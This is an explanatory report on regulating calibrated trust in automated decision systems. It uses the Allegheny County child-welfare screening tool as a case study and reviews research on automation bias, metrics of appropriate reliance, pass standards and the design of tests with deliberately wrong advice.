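# Regulating Calibrated Trust in Automated Decision Systems Through Transparency

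## Trust, reliance and transparency in automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or situation, or recommends one to a human who then decides. Courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices use such systems. The people who work with them sometimes accept wrong outputs and sometimes reject correct ones. Lawmakers have to consider whether rules on transparency, meaning information about a system, could reduce both mistakes. In everyday speech, people use the word "trust" for several things that lawmakers must distinguish when writing such rules. A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania illustrates most of them.

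### The Allegheny hotline

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, the area around Pittsburgh, have used a statistical model when handling telephone reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) says on its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that the model supports professional judgment and does not replace it. The model searches county records and, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024), estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report.

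For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) watched the staff at work and recorded the steps they followed. A caseworker takes the call, gathers information, assesses the risk and recommends for or against an investigation. After making the recommendation, the caseworker runs the model, which returns a score from 1 to 20, and passes the file to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. The first version of the tool, which the county used until November 2018, also labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory". Supervisors could still decline to investigate these cases, but had to document the reason.

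Virginia Eubanks reported in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that caseworkers in Allegheny County felt tempted to move their own estimates of risk towards the model's. The county's Department of Human Services replied in January 2018 that her account contained numerous inaccuracies. If caseworkers did adjust their estimates this way, the supervisor would have received two estimates that looked independent, even though the model had influenced both.

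Legal regulation requires names for the parties involved. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. In Allegheny, the closest match is the research team, led from Auckland University of Technology, that won the county's contract. The county is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The caseworker and the supervisor are overseers, because they receive the output and can accept or override it. The child and the family are the decision subjects.

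The model's output informs the decision when a person oversees it, but would be the decision under full automation. Cheng and colleagues estimated the difference by assuming the county had investigated every case with a score of 15 or more, and no others. The model alone would have sent 71% of Black children and 51% of white children to investigation. Workers who saw the model's score investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, respectively, which cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 9.

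Most real arrangements lie between fully human and fully automated decisions. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen, in *Trustworthy AI* (2023), describe a spectrum that runs from officials who use a spell-checker to systems that settle an application with almost no human input. They add that a human decision can be just as mechanical, as when an official ticks through a checklist. A regulator can therefore infer little about who or what decides from the fact that a person is involved.

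### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Reliance is what the person then does, which may be to accept, check or override the output. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the person's intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator with no time to switch on an automatic controller does not rely on it, however much they trust it. People also rely on a machine more readily when they have little confidence in their own skill.

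Trust and reliance can also differ at the hotline. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that a worker may fully trust the score as an estimate of one kind of risk and still set it aside because the call or a recent investigation matters more in that case. A regulator who counts overrides therefore measures reliance and learns only a little about trust.

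Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the extent to which it deserves the attitude of trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability for the task at hand. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. They also ask whether trust changes as much as the system's capability does, and whether people trust the right function at the right moment. For example, a screener might have good reason to trust a model on families with long county records and much less reason to trust it on a family that has just moved to the area. A single level of trust based on the model's average reliability would be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

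*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covered a decade of work and found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, which writers often confuse with appropriate reliance. Appropriate reliance is easier to define. It means accepting a system's outputs when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong.

### Errors in both directions

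Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for over-reliance, which means accepting wrong outputs, and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. Disuse corresponds to under-reliance, which means rejecting correct outputs. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they can far outnumber true alarms when faults are rare. Suppose one case in a thousand is a real fault, and an alarm catches 99% of real faults but also sounds in 5% of normal cases. In a thousand cases, it will sound about 51 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm because it is usually false will probably ignore it even when there is a real fault.

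Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It produces errors of commission and errors of omission. A hotline worker makes an error of commission by sending a family to investigation because of a high score, even though the facts of the call weigh against it. The worker makes an error of omission by letting a dangerous case go because the model did not flag it.

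Complacency is a related failure, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In the experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to watch the automation detected almost all its failures, while people with other duties missed many more, and experienced pilots did no better.

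Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People who have seen a system err tend to abandon it, sometimes even when they know it is more accurate than human judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias mostly concern diagnosis, where there is a fact to be found, while studies of aversion mostly concern forecasts about people. This difference makes it hard to penalise over-reliance on a risk score, because a family's score of 19 was not necessarily wrong if nothing bad ever happens.

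A software fault at the hotline gave researchers a rare set of scores known to be wrong. For part of the first year and a half, database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct ones. Workers investigated 66% of the cases labeled "mandatory", but only 57% of those given that label by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have noticed real problems that the displayed scores missed, since more than half of the under-scored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

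This is good evidence that overseers don't simply defer, but weaker evidence that they catch most errors. Workers investigated 57% of the families who were labeled by mistake, which is high given that they investigated about 45% of cases overall. The figures can't show whether this was because the label influenced workers or because some of those families were only just below the threshold.

### Bainbridge's irony

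Having a human watch a fallible system is a less effective remedy than it seems. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why in the context of process plants and flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, and these remaining tasks tend to be rare and difficult. As automation improves, more depends on the operator when it fails, but their daily work prepares them less for those failures.

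Later writers on machine learning have sorted her observations into four difficulties. Separating them is useful because a remedy for one may leave the others unchanged.

First, a computer can weigh more factors, and weigh them faster, than a person can follow, so the person overseeing it can only judge whether its decision looks acceptable. But the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, so it is unclear what standard the overseer should apply. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". At the hotline, each referral comes with hundreds of items of administrative data.

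The second problem is attention, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

The third difficulty is the operator's attitude. An operator who has seen a system run acceptably for a long time stops checking it. Lee and See allow that some of this may be sensible, because checking takes effort and failures are rare. But the operator is then also not checking when the rare failure that matters occurs.

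A final concern is that people lose skills they don't use, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which their successors would never have. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same doubt about Allegheny, where the workers who resisted the faulty scores had learned to screen calls before the scores were introduced, and staff who joined later might not do as well.

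Some researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions should not use such tools unless the tools clearly outperform people. Others think this tradition underestimates people. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work is an asset, and that few of the field's own solutions would work without it. The hotline case gives that view some support, because the workers' readiness to depart from the score limited the damage.

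### Four kinds of transparency

Demands for transparency often run together four kinds of information, which help different people.

The most basic disclosure is that a system is in use. A parent who does not know that a model scored the call cannot question the score. This disclosure is useless to the screener, who ran the model and already knows it was used.

Transparency can also cover how well the system performs, and on which cases. Cheng and colleagues summarise an evaluation commissioned by Allegheny County, which found that the tool increased accuracy for children whose cases were investigated and may have slightly decreased it for the others. A screener who knew this would have a reason to check low scores more carefully. Anyone publishing performance figures also needs to explain what the system predicts. The Allegheny model predicts whether a court will remove a child from home,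 which is different from predicting maltreatment.

Another kind of information is how certain a prediction is in a particular case. The hotline's score from 1 to 20 shows where a case ranks by predicted probability, although it looks like a measure of certainty. Each score covers one twentieth of the ranking, so a score of 20 places a child in the top 5% for predicted risk. It does not mean that removal is likely, let alone that the estimate is firm.

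Finally, a system may come with an explanation, a stated reason for one output. The Allegheny tool offered none in the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. They suggest that a list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to open the original records, which held the correct information. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, warn against treating transparency as explanation alone, and suggest that figures on confidence and performance may do more to keep users vigilant.

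### Why more trust is not the goal

Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Their review shows that photographs and a balanced page layout make people trust a website more without making it any more accurate. Governments and companies, however, often speak as if the public's trust in automated systems were too low and transparency would raise it.

General suspicion is not an improvement either. If a system gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 90 cases out of 100, an overseer who accepts every answer makes 10 mistakes. An overseer who overrides 10 answers at random will, on average, correct one error and introduce nine, for a total of 18. Overrides reduce the number of mistakes only if more than half of the overridden answers are wrong. Overseers therefore need to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, and becoming more or less trusting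 does not by itself give them that ability.

Slosser and colleagues object to applying the word "trust" to machines. Drawing on the philosophers Richard Holton and Katherine Hawley, they argue that trusting someone means relying on them to meet a commitment and being ready to feel betrayed if they do not. People can rely on a clock, but they cannot trust it, because it makes no commitments. On this account, "trustworthy AI" is a confusion, and only the human institutions around a system can deserve trust.

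A regulator can accept nearly all of this objection. A rule needs two things that an inspector could in principle measure: how reliable the system is, and whether people's reliance on it follows that reliability. Neither requires the machine to have promised anything. "Calibrated trust" can then be shorthand for an attitude that influences reliance, as in Lee and See's definition. As the objection correctly implies, if machines cannot owe anyone anything, the legal commitments have to come from providers and deployers.

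There is disagreement about what form those commitments should take. Slosser and colleagues report that ethical guidelines for the people who design and operate these systems are by far the most common proposal, while the European Union's AI Act places binding requirements, including human oversight, on the systems themselves. Parasuraman and Riley's account of automation "abuse", which they distinguish from misuse and disuse, supports binding requirements on both the system and its setting. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without regard to the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role is a by-product of the automation. Signing a code of conduct does not let a screener give herself more time per call or access to the original records.

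The case for codes is that the people closest to a system can act on problems that no legislator foresaw. Allegheny County disclosed the fault in its tool and gave outside researchers the data to study it. De-Arteaga and colleagues thank the county for this and remark that choosing to be open about such faults is uncommon, although the faults themselves are common.

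## Measuring whether people rely on a system appropriately

De-Arteaga and colleagues could study how hotline staff handled wrong scores only because a software fault had produced some. An inspector cannot wait for such a fault, so measuring appropriate reliance requires cases with known answers and knowledge of what each person thought before and after seeing the advice.

### Answer, advice, answer

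The standard test comes from research on human advisers. A person answers a case alone, sees the system's advice, and then answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the results into two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their initial answer, out of those where that answer was right and the system was wrong.

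Suppose a person and a system judge the same 200 yes/no cases. The system gets 160 right, and the person, working alone, gets 140 right.

| Before the person sees the advice | Cases | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 112 | 112 |
| Only the system right | 48 | 36 |
| Only the person right | 28 | 14 |
| Neither right | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 162 |

The person switched to the system's answer in 36 of the 48 cases where only the system was right, so relative AI reliance is 75%. They kept their own answer in 14 of the 28 cases where only they were right, so relative self-reliance is 50%. Their final accuracy is 81%, compared with 70% for the person alone and 80% for the system alone. Someone who chose correctly in every disagreement would have scored 94%, missing only the 12 cases that both got wrong.

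Both rates leave out the 124 cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start. If both answers are yes and the person's final answer is also yes, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgement. Schemmer and colleagues also give an ethical reason for asking people to answer first, which is that it matters whether the system's advice led someone to make a mistake or they would have made it anyway. The Allegheny hotline follows a similar order, but the second answer there comes from a different person, so a change may have nothing to do with the score.

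Schemmer and colleagues tried the test on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The model normally classified about 86% of reviews correctly, but the researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that half its advice was wrong. With plain advice, people switched to right advice in 30% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 72%. Another group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the model, and their rates were 39% and 69%. The rise in switching was borderline significant, and the small drop in resistance could easily have been due to chance. Final accuracy was 54% without the highlighting and 56% with it, about the same as when people worked alone. An inspector who measured only accuracy would have missed that people ignored most of the good advice.

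One rate can also rise while the other falls. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment in which relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher for explanations with examples than for those listing the features behind the advice. Relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than with no explanation. The ranges are wide, but people seem to have deferred to the AI more in general, and a rule that required only one of the two rates would have hidden this.

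### One person, several scores

Researchers score this test in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten used Schemmer's approach. Another ten used an older approach that ignores the person's first answer and counts every wrong final answer given after wrong advice as over-reliance. The other two assessed whether the system's influence had helped or harmed.

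The choice of method makes a large difference. In the 200-case example, the system was wrong 40 times and the person ended up wrong in 26 of those cases, so the older method gives an over-reliance rate of 65%. Schemmer's method gives 50% because it leaves out the 12 cases the person would have got wrong anyway. The person also rejected right advice 12 times. The older method divides this by all the right advice they received, which gives an under-reliance rate of 7.5%. Schemmer's method counts only the right advice they needed, which gives 25%.

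Even measures with the same name can be calculated differently. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's research synthesis for Microsoft, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, credits Schemmer and colleagues with a measure of "correct AI reliance" but includes cases where the person was right from the start. Including those cases raises the score of the person in the example from 75% to 92.5%.

A rule that capped over-reliance at 60% would therefore pass this person under one definition and fail them under another, so the rule must specify which cases go in the denominator. Schemmer's rates are better for judging how the advice affected the person. The older count better reflects what matters to a decision subject, who suffers from a wrong decision whether or not the overseer would have made it without the advice.

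Some common measures don't consider whether the advice is correct. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two. Switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the advice. Weight of advice is how far they move a numerical estimate towards it. Someone who puts a risk at 20%, sees the system's figure of 60% and settles on 30% has moved a quarter of the way, which gives a weight of 0.25. Both measure how much a system influences people, but a regulator could not tell from them whether that influence improved their decisions.

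### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

A person can lose accuracy by following a system too often or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these errors in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's level of reliance as the probability of following the system when the person and the system disagree. The person in the example disagreed with the system 76 times and followed it in 50 of those cases (36 rightly and 14 wrongly), or 66%. A perfect judge would have followed it 48 times, or 63%, so by this definition the person over-relies slightly.

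To find out what that excess costs, Guo and colleagues compare four scores:

- The baseline is the better of the person and the system alone, here the system's 80%.
- The benchmark is the best score anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers case by case, here 94%.
- The benchmark at the person's own rate is the best score for someone who also follows the system 50 times. That person would accept all 48 pieces of right advice and two pieces of wrong advice, and score 93%.
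- The actual score is 81%.

The baseline and the benchmark differ by 28 cases. The person lost two of these, or 7% of the possible gain, by relying on the system at the wrong rate, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The person lost another 24, or 86%, by failing to tell good advice from bad, which they call discrimination loss. The person added only the remaining two cases to the system's own performance.

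Telling this person to be more sceptical would achieve very little. They have some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they score higher than the 77% or so that someone would get by following the system equally often but at random.

The 94% assumes that the case files contain enough information to settle every disagreement. If they contained none, the best policy would be to side with the more accurate party every time, which here means following the system in all 76 disagreements and scoring 80%. The ideal level of reliance would then be 100%, not 63%, and the same person would be under-relying. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two limits. For the upper limit, they treat each case as fully knowable, and for the lower one, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group. An inspector should ask for both limits, because a finding of "over-reliance" may depend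 on which one the tester used.

Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with a system's help. Most of the lost accuracy came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. People also followed the system too often, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, people who learned how accurate the model was had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of the important words, but about the same reliance loss.

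Later work has refined this approach in two directions. The first concerns how much a system could add. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the value of assistance depends on what the human and the system know jointly, and a better score for the system alone does not necessarily raise that joint value. Suppose that, in the 200 cases, the system is still right in 160, but these include all 140 that the person gets right. The system's accuracy has not changed, but the best possible joint score falls from 94% to 80%, because the person is no longer right in any case that the system gets wrong. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to measure this in practice, by estimating how much useful information each side has that the other leaves unused.

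The other refinement comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can distinguish two kinds of case from how much evidence they want before saying yes. The first person followed right advice in 75% of the disagreements and wrong advice in 50%. In the theory's standard model, a colleague who follows right advice in 50% and wrong advice in 25% is equally good at telling the two apart but demands more evidence. The colleague scores 78.5%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found a shift in how much evidence people required in an experiment comparing interface designs. Overall accuracy was similar, but people who saw recommendations accepted weaker evidence, and domain expertise did not prevent this.

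When most advice is right, accepting more advice, whether right or wrong, raises the overall score for appropriate reliance, and this can easily be mistaken for better judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one way of presenting the advice and by 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that they had become better at catching errors. Anyone reporting appropriate reliance should have to give separate figures for right and wrong advice.

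### What trust questionnaires miss

Many researchers ask people how much they trust a system, which takes much less effort than any of this. But the answers predict behaviour poorly. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the literature in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation between the two was quite low, so people who say they trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use.

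Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether people's stated trust predicts their reliance on automation. At a US Army laboratory, 17 military aviators did several simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. One questionnaire measured their general willingness to trust technology and another their trust in this automation. The kind of task and the workload predicted how much they used the automation, but neither questionnaire did. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a larger effect, a moderate correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on a system and how often they followed its advice. This accounts for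 only about 18% of the variation between people.

People can rely more on a source that they say they trust less. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems. They rated the experts as more knowledgeable, but social barriers discouraged them from asking.

Questionnaires still have some use. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale whose scores change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy, and which predicts whether people intend to rely on it. A deployer could use such a scale to notice that staff are losing trust in a tool. The larger problem is that even if trust predicted use perfectly, a questionnaire wouldn't show whether that use was appropriate. Someone could accurately report following all of a tool's advice, and the inspector still wouldn't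 know what happens when the advice is wrong.

### Three pass marks

A regulator also has to decide what result is good enough. The most lenient standard is that people do better with the system than without it. The person in the example meets it, scoring 81% with the system and 70% without. But someone who exercised no oversight and copied every answer from the system would also meet it, with a score of 80%.

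A stricter standard requires the person and the system together to outperform whichever of them is better alone. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance this way, and their own participants did not meet the standard. The person in the example meets it by only one percentage point. They rejected the system's answer 26 times and were right in 14 of those cases, a result an inspector could not distinguish from chance.

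The third option considers only cases where the system errs, and requires that people do no worse in them than they would unaided. The person in the example fails this test, having got 28 of the 40 cases where the system was wrong right alone, but only 14 after seeing the advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray images, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the system was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students the fall was 9.6 points, though they gained 4.4 points overall. Hardly anyone who ever listens to advice could pass this test if it were applied literally, because any right answer changed by wrong advice counts as a loss, so a usable version would set a maximum loss.

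People working with a system do not, on average, meet the stricter standard of outperforming both the person alone and the system alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with a system did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the system alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in most official decisions.

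The result depended heavily on whether the person or the system was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both (effect size 0.46), but when the system was better, the combination did worse than the system (−0.54). One set of experiments in the sample used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the system scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. On identifying birds, the system also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to believe the system, though the experiments were not designed to test this hypothesis.

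Guo and colleagues give another reason for caution about the hotel reviews. In the experiment they re-analysed, even a perfectly rational person could have improved only marginally on the system alone, so hardly anyone could have passed. Before applying the strict mark, a regulator should therefore calculate how much improvement is possible. If there is almost none, the regulator can learn little about the overseers from a failure.

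The overall results are similar for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract data. Across 420 papers, people with a system again outperformed people alone (0.53) but fell short of the better of the person or the system working alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Results were better where the human and the system did different parts of the job. Explanations, which had made no difference in the earlier analysis, were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both patterns are correlations across very different experiments, and the researchers' checks of the agents' work were small.

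Even the lenient standard has proved hard to meet in courts, where reliance can be tested outside the laboratory. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, concludes that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

For public decisions, it seems sensible to combine the lenient mark with a limit on the loss when the system errs. The strict mark is more useful for diagnosis. If a system keeps outperforming the people who oversee it, someone should ask what the oversight is for. It may still be justified, because the experiments measured performance on a task and the law may require a human for other reasons.

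### Planning a test with seeded errors

Real errors may be too rare, or come to light too late, for an inspector to measure how people respond to them. Testers therefore mix deliberately wrong advice with correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one such study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

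A tester has to decide how many wrong-advice cases to include. Suppose a deployer has redesigned its interface and hopes that people will now accept 15% of wrong advice instead of 30%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, and a 5% risk, counting both directions, of reporting a difference when there is none. The usual formula for the number of cases per interface is:

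n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.30, p₂ = 0.15 and their average p̄ = 0.225, this comes to about 121 wrong-advice cases for each interface.

That would be enough if every answer came from a different person. In practice each person judges many cases, and a gullible person's answers resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. If it is 0.1 and each person sees 20 wrong-advice cases, the tester must multiply the total by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9. This raises the requirement to about 351 cases per interface, or 18 people.

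A study needs fewer judgments in total if it uses more people and gives each of them fewer cases. With five wrong-advice cases per person, the multiplier is only 1.4, so 34 people judging 170 such cases between them are enough. If one piece of advice in ten is wrong, those 34 people judge 1,700 cases in all, while the 18 people would have to judge 3,600.

Two things can further increase the number of cases a test needs. Schemmer's relative self-reliance counts only cases that people would have got right alone, so if they would have got 70% right, the tester needs about 500 cases instead of 351. The tester also has to check whether people still accept correct advice, because an interface that made them suspicious of all advice would reduce their acceptance of wrong advice too. The test plan should state in advance how large a fall in acceptance of correct advice is tolerable.

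Small tests can mislead about who is at risk. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who each assessed 20 brain scans twice, with and without the system, for a total of 360 readings, which met the study's target for sample size. When the system marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the system. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. But very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study lost almost half their accuracy, so a regulator should not exempt senior staff from testing based on results from a few readers.

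The easiest way to shorten a test is to make errors more common. Half the advice was wrong in Schemmer's test, and 30% was wrong in Dratsch's. But people may also be better at catching errors when errors are more common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research on baggage screening, which has found that people detect fewer targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and are less willing to report a target. If the same applies to errors in advice, a test with many errors will overstate how well overseers catch them when they are rare. But at an error rate of 2%, a person has to judge 1,000 cases to see 20 errors.

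### Missing answers and people who know they are being tested

The methods described so far require the tester to know the right answers. For an X-ray, a later scan or a panel of experts may supply them. But when a system makes a forecast about a person, the decision often prevents anyone from learning the answer. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released.

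*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes a way to compare decisions despite this gap. Researchers randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees the system's recommendation. The cases with and without a recommendation are then alike on average, so the researchers can attribute differences in the decisions to the advice. They can also compare the judge's decisions with those the system would have made alone. In a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, the recommendations did not make a judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. The judge decides each case only once, which makes the design easier to use in a working court, but researchers cannot tell whether the judge changed their mind in any particular case.

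Advice may also be partly right, as when a system drafts a long report that contains one false statement. A good decision to rely on a system can still turn out badly. Passi and colleagues draw on Fok and Weld's distinction between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the person's strategy. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should accept the system's answer, even in the rare case where it proves wrong. A judge reviewing a single accident should therefore ask what the overseer could have known about the system's reliability at the time. Across many decisions, outcomes are a fairer guide because bad luck tends to even out.

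Testing people may also change how they behave. Schemmer's participants earned an extra 12 cents for every right answer. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may also make people think harder or defend their first view. Fogliato and colleagues compared people who answered first with people who saw a risk score straight away, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues, who re-analysed the data, think this conclusion needs another look because the best achievable scores differed between the two groups. The choice of participants is also a problem. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated system. A deployer should test its own staff on the real system, with files like those they normally handle.

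Airports test baggage screeners during their daily work. As screeners look at X-ray images of real luggage, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this measures screeners' performance and gives them regular feedback, which they otherwise lack because real threats are so rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a programme in which screeners must take remedial training if their monthly results fall below a set standard.

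Such a programme may make screeners more alert, so a regulator cannot use their scores to judge how people perform in places without one. Where the programme is permanent, the extra alertness is a benefit and the scores reflect normal working conditions. The programme would be harder to copy at a child-welfare hotline, because a false low score on a real call could leave a child in danger, whereas a fake gun only briefly delays a passenger. The county could instead put false scores in closed files and mix these files with new referrals so that staff can't tell them apart, provided that someone removes the closed files before anyone contacts a family.

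## Why people over-rely, and which designs reduce it

A test with planted errors shows a deployer how often staff accept wrong advice, but not why. The deployer needs to know the reason, because a fix for one cause may do nothing about another. For example, a warning about automation bias does not help a caseworker who has no time to open the file.

Researchers have focused on six causes of over-reliance: systems that are usually right, competing demands on attention, the effort of checking, weak accountability, fluent output and fading skill. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes early evidence that relying on AI tools encourages automation bias and weakens critical thinking. It also warns that evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Most experiments on over-reliance last an hour or two, so researchers know far more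 about single sessions than about months of daily use.

### A system that is usually right

People who work with an accurate system learn that checking it rarely finds an error, so they check less. In aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control, operators generally catch more failures when the automation is less reliable. Over-reliance is therefore most dangerous with systems that perform well enough for people to stop watching but still make mistakes that matter.

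Automation bias can account for a large share of the mistakes people make with an AI system. In a crossover trial, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee MRI scans, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order and 14 days apart. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the system and 96.4% with it. They still made 290 mistakes with the system, and the researchers attributed 132 (45.5%) to automation bias, because the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without the system's wrong advice.

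The 45.5% is a share of the mistakes that remained after the system had helped clinicians correct 833 others, so it can mislead as a measure of over-reliance. A better measure is the error rate on scans where the system was wrong and the clinician had been right alone. With the system, clinicians got about 24% of these scans wrong. Some of these mistakes may have come from clinicians being inconsistent from one reading to the next. But when the system was right, clinicians went from a right answer to a wrong one on fewer than 1% of scans, so inconsistency probably explains little of the 24%, unless the scans the system got wrong were also unusually hard for people.

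The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all of them denied that the system had misled them. A deployer is therefore unlikely to discover this problem by asking staff.

Over-reliance may arise partly from how people look at the evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. When the AI missed a cancer, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell by 32 percentage points. Readers also fixated less, which suggests that some of them never looked properly at the evidence of a tumour, rather than looking at it and rejecting it.

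In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is a summary for policymakers and does not give the size of the effect. If he is right, an agency could run a successful trial of a new tool, with faster work and few complaints, while its staff were losing the habit of checking its output.

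### Competing demands

People with several tasks tend to shift their attention from the automated task to the ones only they can do, but only if they believe the automation can work unsupervised. The effect disappears when the automation is visibly unreliable, so the shift is partly a decision about where attention is needed, not just a result of limited attention.

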